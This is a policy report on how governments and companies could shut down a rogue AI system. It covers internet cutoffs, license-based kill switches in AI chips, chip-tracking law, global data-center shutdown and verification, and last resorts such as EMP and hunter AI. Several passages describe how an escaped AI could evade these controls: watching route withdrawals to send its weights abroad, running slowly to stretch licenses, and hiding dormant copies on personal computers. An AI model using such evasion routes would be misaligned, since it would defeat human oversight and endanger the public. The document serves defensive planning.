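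### Could the countries with the most AI computing do the same?

Cowie (2013) suggested estimating a country's risk of disconnection by counting the companies that connect directly to foreign internet providers. The risk is severe if there are only one or two, as in Syria and North Korea, while a country with more than 40 is "likely to be extremely resistant", according to the 2012 version of the analysis, quoted in Quartz. About 32 countries were in this group, including the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, according to Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen in Your Country?* The ratings are old, but the US internet has only grown since.

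| Country | Networks | Links abroad | Who controls the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | 3 | 2 undersea cables | Mainly one state company |
| Egypt, 2011 | 51 | Undersea cables, mostly through one exchange | Mainly the state telecom company |
| Iran, 2026 | About 550 | 2 gateways | The state telecom company and a research institute |
| United States | More than 10,000 | More than 80 undersea cable systems, plus land links | Many private companies |

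Iran has about ten times as many networks as Egypt had, but it was still easy to cut off because nearly all its traffic passes through one state company. The number of independent gateways therefore matters much more than the number of networks. It also matters whether the gateways' owners are willing to obey a shutdown order. *The internet's weakest links* (2013) notes that Renesys rated China "low risk" even though the Chinese government had cut off internet access in the province of Xinjiang for ten months in 2009 and 2010.

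The United States would have to order dozens of companies to disconnect, under legal powers that no president has used this way. Some would comply at once, but others would consult their lawyers first. As long as a few links stayed open, routers would automatically send traffic through them, as they are designed to do when other links fail.

Even a perfect cut at the US border would leave the domestic internet working. Most of the world's known AI computing power is in the US, so an AI agent there could still reach most of the machines it might want to move to and many of its likely victims. Stopping domestic traffic too would mean shutting down networks in every state. Cutting off one region is more realistic in a country like Afghanistan, where the Taliban could cut a province's fiber, than in the US. Isolating Northern Virginia, for example, would disrupt service far away because other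 places' traffic passes through it.

Egypt's method would work best in a small country with few network links abroad and large data centers that serve foreign customers. Cutting those links could keep a model from leaving the country or attacking anyone outside it. But if an American company owned the machines, its engineers in the United States would lose remote control of them, and the model would keep running until local staff stopped it.

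### Who would lose more from the cut

The most useful network cuts are small. When an agent depends on a hosted model, the host can block the agent's account. Responders can isolate the known machines of an agent that runs its own model, as long as they find every connection. Both measures leave the responders' communications intact.

A national shutdown could hamper the responders more than the AI system. An agent with its own model would keep working inside its data center, and it could attack again as soon as the connections returned. Responders would need the internet to search companies' logs, cancel stolen credentials, warn victims and send them software fixes. *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”* (Madory, 2025) reports that Afghanistan's shutdown included telephone service. CBS News (2025) reports that air traffic control systems went offline, flights stopped and people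 couldn't use banking services.

A national cut might also warn the system. In Iran, the state telecom company began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC on January 8, nearly five hours before most traffic began to fall. Route announcements are public, so a capable agent could watch for such changes. Five hours is long enough to send a terabyte of weights abroad twice over a one-gigabit-per-second line. A government that decides on a national cut should isolate the suspected sites first and prepare the wider shutdown without changing any public routes.

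## Off switches built into AI chips

Cutting power or cables works only at places that responders have found and can reach. A switch inside an AI chip would stay with the chip, even if a smuggler moved it to an unmarked building abroad. NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, rejects the idea in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's chips do not have such a switch and never should.

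The main designs differ in what makes the chip stop:

| Design | What stops the chip | Could it cover chips already sold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop signal | A command from outside | Only if they can already receive and obey one | A disconnected chip never gets the command |
| Firmware lock | Its license runs out, and its built-in software halts it | Yes, if the owner installs an update | One flaw in the software can defeat it |
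| Lock in the circuits | Its license runs out, and thousands of small circuits halt it | No | Manufacturers would need years to introduce it |

A chip that relies on a stop signal keeps working until the signal reaches it. Someone hiding the chip can block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet or shielding it from radio signals. A licensed chip needs to receive a cryptographic permission repeatedly to keep working. The authorities can stop it by not renewing its license, even if they have no connection to it and don't know where it is. Blocking their messages would only make the chip stop sooner. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes from coming on.

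### A lock in the firmware

James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, has published designs for both kinds of license lock. Firmware is the basic software that a device loads when it starts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) explains how a firmware update could make existing AI chips depend on licenses.

The lock relies on digital signatures. A regulator signs each license with a secret private key. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Each license names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The chip accepts a license only if the signature is valid, the license names that chip and the serial number is higher than the last one used. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero until it gets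 another valid license. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under a week.

Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary hardware already. According to the product brief that Petrie quotes, the chip checks its firmware before starting and can block a return to older versions. Petrie thought that engineers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the lock could reach customers within a year at best. These are rough guesses because manufacturers don't publish the details needed for firmer estimates. Part of the idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock some of a chip's functions (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

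Owners would have to install the update. A government could compel them to or make installation a condition of future purchases, but a thief would have no reason to comply. An owner could also save up licenses and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests the regulator send a chip new licenses only after receiving proof that the chip has used the old ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes periodic authorization for chips. It acknowledges that firmware can't provide perfect security, so the goal is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is sensible for export controls, but an emergency shutdown needs more, because a single rack of working chips may be enough to run a copy of a model.

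### Petrie's lock in the circuits

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the lock into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the circuits that do the computing, and each controls something essential, such as the routing of data. Every block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
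2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, as a challenge. The chip's owner passes it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the license is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
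6. At zero, the block halts the circuits it controls until a new license arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using one license twice. It is 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its license twice a day for five years, the chance that the next number would match an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up very little of a similar chip:

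10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion transistors = 0.5%

The design is meant to resist a well-funded private group that secretly tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a national government that possesses the chips. Petrie's main defense is repetition. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas an attacker on a computer network usually needs only one success.

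This design exists only on paper. Petrie calculated the size of the blocks from published circuits but did not build a chip or try to break one. A leading chip designer would have to adopt the idea and make sure that every useful path through the chip included the blocks. A mistake in the blocks could also stop legitimate customers' chips from working.

If it worked, the lock would make other shutdown methods more effective. After a blackout, hidden chips with Petrie's blocks could not restart their old programs until they received new licenses, because their allowances would reset to zero. Cutting a site's network connections would also prevent renewals, so its chips would stop when their allowances ran out. The same would happen to the chips of every innocent user in the area. After a blackout, for example, a hospital's AI chips would be useless until someone could reach the authorizer.

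Even with licenses, investigators would still need to find the source of an incident. The authorizer can easily refuse a thief who has no account with it. In the earlier example of an agent on rented racks, however, the chips belong to a legitimate owner, whose software would probably renew the licenses automatically. Until investigators traced the agent to that owner, the authorizer could be sure of stopping it only by refusing to renew everyone's licenses.

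### How long a license should last

Suppose each license lasts T hours and each chip renews when its license expires, with renewals spread evenly over time. When the authorizer starts refusing renewals, some chips have just renewed and others are about to. The chips stop after T/2 hours on average, and the last one stops after T hours.

An accidental loss of contact has exactly the same effect as a refusal. An outage of d hours stops a share d/T of the chips, or all of them if it lasts T hours or more:

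| License lasts | Average time to stop | Last chip stops | Chips stopped by a 1-hour outage | By a 12-hour outage | By a 2-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 4% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 0.6% | 7% | 29% |

Owners could protect themselves against outages by renewing licenses early. If every chip renewed its license halfway through its term, T, none would stop during an outage shorter than T/2. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour license, 12 hours for a one-day license and three and a half days for a one-week license. But early renewal would also slow a deliberate shutdown, because no chip would stop before T/2 and the average time to stop would rise to three-quarters of T.

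One-hour licenses would work faster than the June 2026 order to Anthropic did, but even a short loss of connection could interrupt AI services. One-week licenses would last through most outages, including one as long as Afghanistan's 47-hour internet shutdown if owners renewed early, but they would give a dangerous system days to act. Petrie favors licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to restore contact. One-day licenses are a reasonable compromise for chips in well-connected data centers, but they would still work far more slowly than a working software command. Licenses are therefore better suited to chips that nobody can reach another way.

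The authorizer's workload also matters. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion signatures for each round of renewals, or 240 billion a day if licenses lasted one hour.

These times are right only if a chip uses up its allowance at a steady rate. Petrie's blocks count operations, so a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could make a one-day license last ten days. It would do no more work in total, but an agent that works slowly can still do harm. O'Gara and colleagues list elapsed time among the quantities a chip could measure instead. That would remove the loophole if the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't tamper with.

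### How quickly new chips would take over

A lock in the circuits would cover only chips made after manufacturers adopted it. Petrie expected in 2024 that a secure hardware version would take two to four years to reach new chips. After that, coverage would depend on how fast the world's stock of AI computing grew. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen, of Epoch AI, that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every 10 months. If every new chip has the switch and no old chip retires, the share of computing power with the switch is:

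share = 1 − 2^(−months since adoption ÷ doubling time in months)

| Time since the switch became standard | Share if computing doubles every 10 months | Share if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 37% |
| 2 years | 81% | 60% |
| 4 years | 96% | 84% |

The second column of shares shows how much longer the change would take if growth slowed. The change would be slower measured by number of chips than by computing power, because newer chips are faster.

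Even 96% coverage might not be enough. The older chips would make up a shrinking share of the total, but their number would fall only as they broke or were scrapped. If the switch became standard today, the chips without it would be all those now in use, which have an IT power of roughly 34 GW by Epoch AI's central estimate. If one copy of a model needs 125 kW, they could run about 270,000 copies.

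The switch would therefore become useful against training long before it became useful against running a finished model. Within a few years, a developer trying to train a leading model on unlocked chips would have only a small and aging part of the world's computing power available, but someone who just wanted to run a model could buy a few old racks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing before governments can rely on chips' built-in security features. A shutdown plan would need the same replacements, and nobody could be sure of having found every old chip.

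### The fight over the keys

Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips run medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic systems, and one compromised control could shut them down. The company compares the idea to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says such backdoors undermined users' trust.

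Part of this objection does not apply to license schemes. Nvidia mainly objects to controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent, but a buyer could know from the start that a chip needed licenses. A law could also exempt the chips in medical scanners and radar. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. But some hospitals depend on AI services that run in those data centers, so exempting the hospitals' own equipment would not fully protect them.

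Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Thousands of blocks would make a chip difficult to unlock, but they would all accept licenses issued with the authorizer's private key. Anyone who stole the key could disable the switch by issuing unlimited licenses. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, no one could issue licenses and the chips would stop working permanently.

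Petrie proposes dividing control of licensing among several independent parties, so that no single theft would be enough to approve a license. If three organizations each held a key and any two could approve a license, a thief would have to steal two keys. An attacker who wanted to disable the chips permanently would have to destroy two, including their backups. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, though each backup must also be guarded against theft.

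Petrie would build the public keys into the circuits at the factory to prevent tampering, so nobody could replace them on a finished chip if the matching private keys were stolen. Using different keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a theft to one batch. If the connection to the authorizer failed, longer licenses would give owners time to deliver the challenges and licenses by satellite, or even on a storage device carried by hand.

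These measures protect better against outsiders than against a government that abuses its own switch. Baker and colleagues urge caution about any compliance-checking system that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Within one country, a court could be one of those parties, but it is much harder to say whether rival governments would share the keys.

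Foreign customers already distrust American chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese data centers to comply with US export controls. Nvidia denied the allegation, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a requirement to track chips would suggest growing US government control over American AI technology.

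The designers' replies offer these customers little reassurance. Sharing the keys would not reassure a buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta if all the key holders were American. The June 2026 order, which barred every foreigner from two of Anthropic's models, gave such buyers a concrete reason to worry. Some might switch to Chinese chips without the lock, and then the share of the world's AI computing that a US authorizer could stop would be smaller than in the table.

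### Chip-location law

Congress has so far worked on ways to locate AI chips and has avoided requiring a way to shut them down. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks, and exporters to report evidence of diversion or tampering.

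Later drafts allowed more use of methods that don't involve the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep continuous control of their chips, or electronic location checks. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) called for a study of possible mechanisms, their costs, and incentives for the industry to adopt them.

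The bill also explicitly does not require an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which it may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause does not forbid manufacturers from adding either feature voluntarily.

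The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

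As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3 (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's known AI computing is.

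### How location checks work, and Nvidia's version

An electronic location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that identifies the chip, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond has made a round trip of at most 200 km, and the chip can't be more than 100 km away. Several servers can narrow down the area. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 could cover the world with good accuracy.

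In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters put the typical error of location checks at about 60 miles, which is usually close enough to identify the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. Neither is precise enough to distinguish between neighboring data centers in northern Virginia or locate a single rack. The checks also can't show who is using a chip or which model it is running.

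Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an optional service for data center operators. A small program on each server sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, which uses cryptography to check that the chips are genuine and unaltered. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, which lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to US government auditors.

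The software covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than OpenAI alone uses. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. It also reports that the cryptographic check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

In an emergency, these records could add to the sales and shipping data that investigators already use. A chip that suddenly stopped reporting would be a clue, though most such chips would probably be broken or disconnected. The software has no command to stop a chip. A future licensing system could link location checks to shutdown by renewing a chip's license only if the chip answered from an approved location. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would prevent the Commerce Department from using that law to require such a system.

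## Shutting down AI computing worldwide

Turning off every large AI data center in the world is mostly a political problem. The sites are big and have known owners, and their staff could stop most of them within hours if enough governments agreed. Stopping an AI system that has copied itself to computers anywhere in the world is much harder and may have no technical solution. Such a system could keep running even if governments shut down every large data center.

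### How few would have to act

Two research groups have estimated where the world's AI computing is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* relies on customs records of chip imports. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses public evidence on 9,946 data centers to identify those with signs of AI use, such as liquid cooling and high power density. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips, wherever they are.

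| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Location of AI data center capacity planned for 2030 | 73% | 5% | Xie and colleagues |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | At least 70% | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |

The American and Chinese governments could order about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power shut down. By 2030, ten countries will have 93% of the capacity if companies carry out their published plans. Five American companies own most of the world's capacity, and Google alone owns about a quarter. These companies could also shut down many of their machines abroad remotely, without waiting for the host country to act.

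A shutdown by ten countries would probably end every leading training run, because few sites elsewhere could support one. It would not end the use of finished models, since other countries would still have about 3.4 GW, or 7% of the capacity planned for 2030. If one copy of a model needs 250 kW, including cooling, that is enough to run more than 13,000 copies.

Smuggled chips add to the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. The Chinese government may not know where all of these chips are, and their owners would have good reason to keep them off any list.

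### Attribution and cooperation in RAND's exercise

Governments would also need to agree on what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's top national security advisers. At the start, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

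The players could not settle on a response before they knew the cause. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They did not think the United States could do both. If it wrongly blamed China, it might spend the first week threatening the country whose help it needed most.

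The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Once they knew the cause, players in all four runs considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that predated the crisis. But every player played an American official, so the exercise is no evidence of how Beijing would respond.

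### The case for building the switch early

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI across the whole industry before anyone decides to use it. In one plan they analyze, "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. Depending on how well the monitoring worked, the chips would stay off or run only approved workloads.

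Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the technology is for each part of such a plan. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means the measure still needs significant work, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring data centers | High |
| Restricting chips at the data center, for example with kill switches | High |
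| Moving AI chips into a small number of declared data centers | Medium |
| Restricting chips through their own hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

The measures for data centers are mostly ready but still need agreement and money. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because it gets harder the longer governments wait. There are more machines to track each year, and it is hard to find out where the older ones went.

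They also analyze a ban on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories produce advanced chips, and rival states could check from outside that these had stopped. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). A ban would not stop machines already running, so it would not help in an emergency, but it would keep the number of machines from growing.

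Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cutoff almost impossible, also favors early planning. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers what the United States could do alone at short notice and finds no option likely to work. If governments planned together beforehand, they could carry out many local and national shutdowns at once, with less damage than a single drastic measure would cause.

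In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that leaders are also more likely to approve a shutdown if they know that preparations will keep food, medicine and power available. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, which stop activity briefly and are easy to reset. Governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. He reserves deliberate, escalating measures for a hostile AI, which would adapt to a fixed response.

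### How states could check each other

A government that turned off its own data centers would want proof that its rivals had done the same. Electricity use is the simplest evidence. A large site that stops computing uses far less power, and a sealed meter at its substation could report the drop to other countries within seconds. Inspectors would also need meters on on-site generators, which Xie and colleagues project will supply 20% of the electricity for AI data centers in the United States by 2030.

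If a one-gigawatt site cut its power use by 99%, the remaining 10 MW could still run 40 copies of a model at 250 kW each. Idle servers also draw power, which could hide a few working racks. An agreement should therefore require staff to open the breakers, not just end the jobs.

Thermal images from aircraft or satellites can show whether a large data center has shut down, without access to the site. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment shows up in these images. When a large site shuts down, that equipment goes cold within hours. Thermal images work less well on small sites, because a single rack gives off no more heat than many ordinary commercial buildings.

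To help confirm a shutdown, tamper-resistant cameras could watch a data center's circuit breakers and server racks, and inspectors could seal the breakers and count the chips against a list. Inspectors who have to fly in would arrive too late to confirm an emergency shutdown, so the largest sites would need either live camera feeds or staff from other countries stationed there permanently.

All these checks are easier if buildings with AI chips contain no other servers. In a mixed building, inspectors can't treat power use as proof of AI computing, and the owner can't open the main breaker without stopping everyone else's servers. Outsiders also have trouble telling which buildings contain AI chips. Xie and colleagues found direct public evidence of AI use at only 181 sites and had to infer the rest from features such as cooling. Moving AI chips into declared data centers would solve much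 of this, and having a large group of them anywhere else would then be a violation. But the move would take years and cost the owners a lot of money.

Each side might also refuse to go first. Governments could get around this by shutting down in steps, each turning off a tenth of its capacity and then waiting until meters show that the others have done the same. At half an hour per step, the shutdown would take five hours. That is too slow to contain a system that can copy itself in minutes, so governments should immediately shut down any site that might hold the dangerous system.

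### Cheating, enforcement and power

A country could gain a lot by cheating. If the United States turned off its 72% of the world's AI computing power and everyone else kept going, China's share of the computing power still running would rise from 10% to 36%. The gain would grow with the length of the shutdown, since three extra days of training would hardly change the balance between two countries but an extra year might decide it. States are therefore more likely to keep a promise to stop for a few days than one to halt AI development indefinitely.

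Governments would also have legitimate reasons to keep some machines on. In every run of the exercise, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. An exemption for defense would be reasonable, but inspectors would find it hard to tell a defensive model from any other without seeing secret work.

No authority above states can punish one that refuses. Other countries could stop selling it chips, but that would take months or years to have an effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a plan, also discussed by Barnett and colleagues, in which states deter each other from building dangerous AI by threatening sabotage. Sabotage could stop a site quickly, but the targeted state might treat it as an act of war, as the players in RAND's exercise would have.

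A worldwide off switch could also give too much power to whoever controls it. A government with the only exemption would have the only advanced AI still running. MIRI's researchers accept that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but they argue that stopping dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusion. They also worry that unrestricted AI could help a small group entrench its own rule.

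Countries could limit this danger by each keeping control of their own switches and promising to use them under agreed conditions. No government could then turn off another country's hospitals, but any country could refuse to act when those conditions were met. For a shutdown of a few days, this is probably the better arrangement. The agreement would also need a standard of evidence, because a country could invent an emergency to make its rivals stop.

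### Copies on ordinary computers

Even if every data center cooperated fully, the shutdown would not reach a copy of a model on a home computer. Barnett and colleagues don't know whether anyone could shut down an AI that has spread widely across personal computers.

A model's size largely determines where it can run, because the computer has to keep all of its weights in memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

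Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Users can compress a model to about 4 bits per weight, usually with some loss of quality.

Stanford HAI compares two models that show how much the requirements can vary. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion weights and matches Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger. OLMo's developers achieved this by choosing and cleaning its training data more carefully.

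| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Grok 4 | About 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

The best graphics cards for gaming have 24 to 32 GB of memory, so one could run the compressed version of OLMo. A compressed model the size of Grok 4 would fit on 18 H100 chips with 80 GB each, which would take three standard servers drawing about 30 kW in total. A small company could run them in an ordinary office building, and nobody could tell that building from its neighbors using satellite images or electricity readings.

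These figures don't prove that a dangerous system could run on a gaming computer, because matching a larger model on several tests is much easier than breaking into well-defended networks for weeks without help. An AI dangerous enough to justify a worldwide shutdown would probably be among the largest models of its time, at least at first. But if developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models, equally dangerous systems will need less and less hardware, and a plan that covers only data centers will become less useful every year.

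Authorities could also try to monitor personal computers, but MIRI's researchers hope to exempt them and consider the necessary technology far from ready. Such monitoring would also mean watching what people do on their own machines, which many countries would not accept. Before an AI spreads, strict identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites could make it harder for the AI to rent machines or pay people to run copies of it.

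### Three last resorts

Vermeer examines what the United States could do if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival. He considers only measures that the country could carry out alone and that could reach the whole world, so he leaves out power cuts at data centers.

The most destructive method is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated high above the Earth. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Its effect on computers is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse and many devices have some protection against surges. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and that nobody could know the real effect without setting off such a weapon. As a rough illustration, he calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about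 150 detonations.

The side effects are much easier to predict. The pulse could wreck power grids, and other nuclear states would probably mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons. The pulse might also hurt people more than the AI, which could recover from backups while its opponents had no electricity or telephones. In the worst case, the United States would cause a blackout that nobody could quickly reverse, while well-shielded data centers kept running on their generators. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that authorities should instead cut power to the targets if they know where they are.

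A global internet shutdown would aim to contain the AI by stopping its copies from spreading and coordinating. National shutdowns work where a few companies control the links abroad, but the whole internet has no such bottleneck. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

| Method | What would have to happen | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Route withdrawal | Nearly all the largest network companies withdraw their routes together | Most are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes |
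| Shutting down the domain name system, the directory that turns web names into numeric addresses | All 12 organizations that run its central servers turn them off | Other computers keep copies of the directory, and an AI can use the numbers directly |
| Physical disconnection | Staff disconnect major internet exchanges and undersea cables | More than 1,500 exchanges and 600 cables exist or are planned, besides private links and satellites |

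The domain name system may be the most practical target, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its root servers are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. About a day after those servers were shut down, most people would be unable to reach websites by name. But the system exists mainly for human convenience, so people would lose more than the AI. Physical disconnection would be harder to evade. Cutting 10 to 20 of the biggest internet exchanges, along with groups of cables, could disrupt most traffic. This would slow an AI's spread but not fully stop it.

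Like a national shutdown, all three methods would disrupt essential services, leave existing copies of the AI running, and make those copies harder to find.

The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue system had less. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system's copies and delete them. Both would have to break into other people's computers, which could cause a lot of damage even if the programs worked as intended.

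The main difficulty is control. A hunter that has to ask people before acting might lose to an opponent that doesn't, but one free to act alone could become a second rogue system. A built-in off switch would help people remove the vermin afterward, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. The hunter could, however, use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are highly speculative.

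This option conflicts with a worldwide shutdown of data centers, because the defenders would need some of the machines that the shutdown turns off. The hunter would also need a working network to reach its targets. Vermeer suggests releasing the AI tools first, restricting the internet afterward, and using the pulse only as a last resort. Governments that wanted to keep this option would have to decide in advance which data centers stay on and how to keep the rogue system out of them.

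### Before anyone turns the machines back on

A worldwide shutdown, like a regional blackout, only pauses an AI system unless someone removes it before the restart. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing an AI from neutralizing it, and warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on many devices and wait for the shutdown to end.

Data center staff can search for copies of an AI model before restarting the machines and erase the disks if necessary, but nobody can do that for every personal computer in the world. A copy saved on a switched-off laptop uses no power, gives off no heat and sends no traffic, so none of the checks that work on a data center would find it.

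## What a shutdown would cost

The harm from an emergency shutdown depends mostly on how much it disrupts beyond the AI system. If one company's computing jobs are stopped, the company loses sales and its users lose some of their work. Turning off a shared data center also stops the other tenants' services. Cutting a region's electricity or a country's internet disrupts almost everything else there, and a blackout can kill people. A wider shutdown causes the harms of a narrower one, plus larger ones that are harder to estimate.

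### The AI companies' lost sales

OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported. Anthropic disclosed $17 billion for the third quarter in a securities filing. That gives a simple estimate of what each would lose in a day:

OpenAI: $50 billion ÷ 365 days = $137 million

Anthropic: $17 billion ÷ 92 days = $185 million

Anthropic and OpenAI would together lose about $322 million a day. Their revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't.

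A one-day shutdown would probably cost the companies less than this. Many subscribers pay by the month and wouldn't get a refund for one missing day, though business customers who pay for each request would stop paying at once. A long shutdown could cost more, because customers might move to a rival whose models were still running. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) studied how developers could restrict or withdraw a model after release. They list reputational, financial and legal risks that discourage a company from doing so, and warn that a cautious company could fall behind careless rivals.

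The rent on the idle chips is a better guide than sales to the cost of stopping a training run, because the model being trained has no customers yet. If an H100-equivalent rents for $1 to $2 an hour, shutting down Amazon's New Carlisle site for a day would waste $20 million to $39 million. Shutting down Colossus 2, the largest site, would waste $35 million to $71 million.

### The users' lost work

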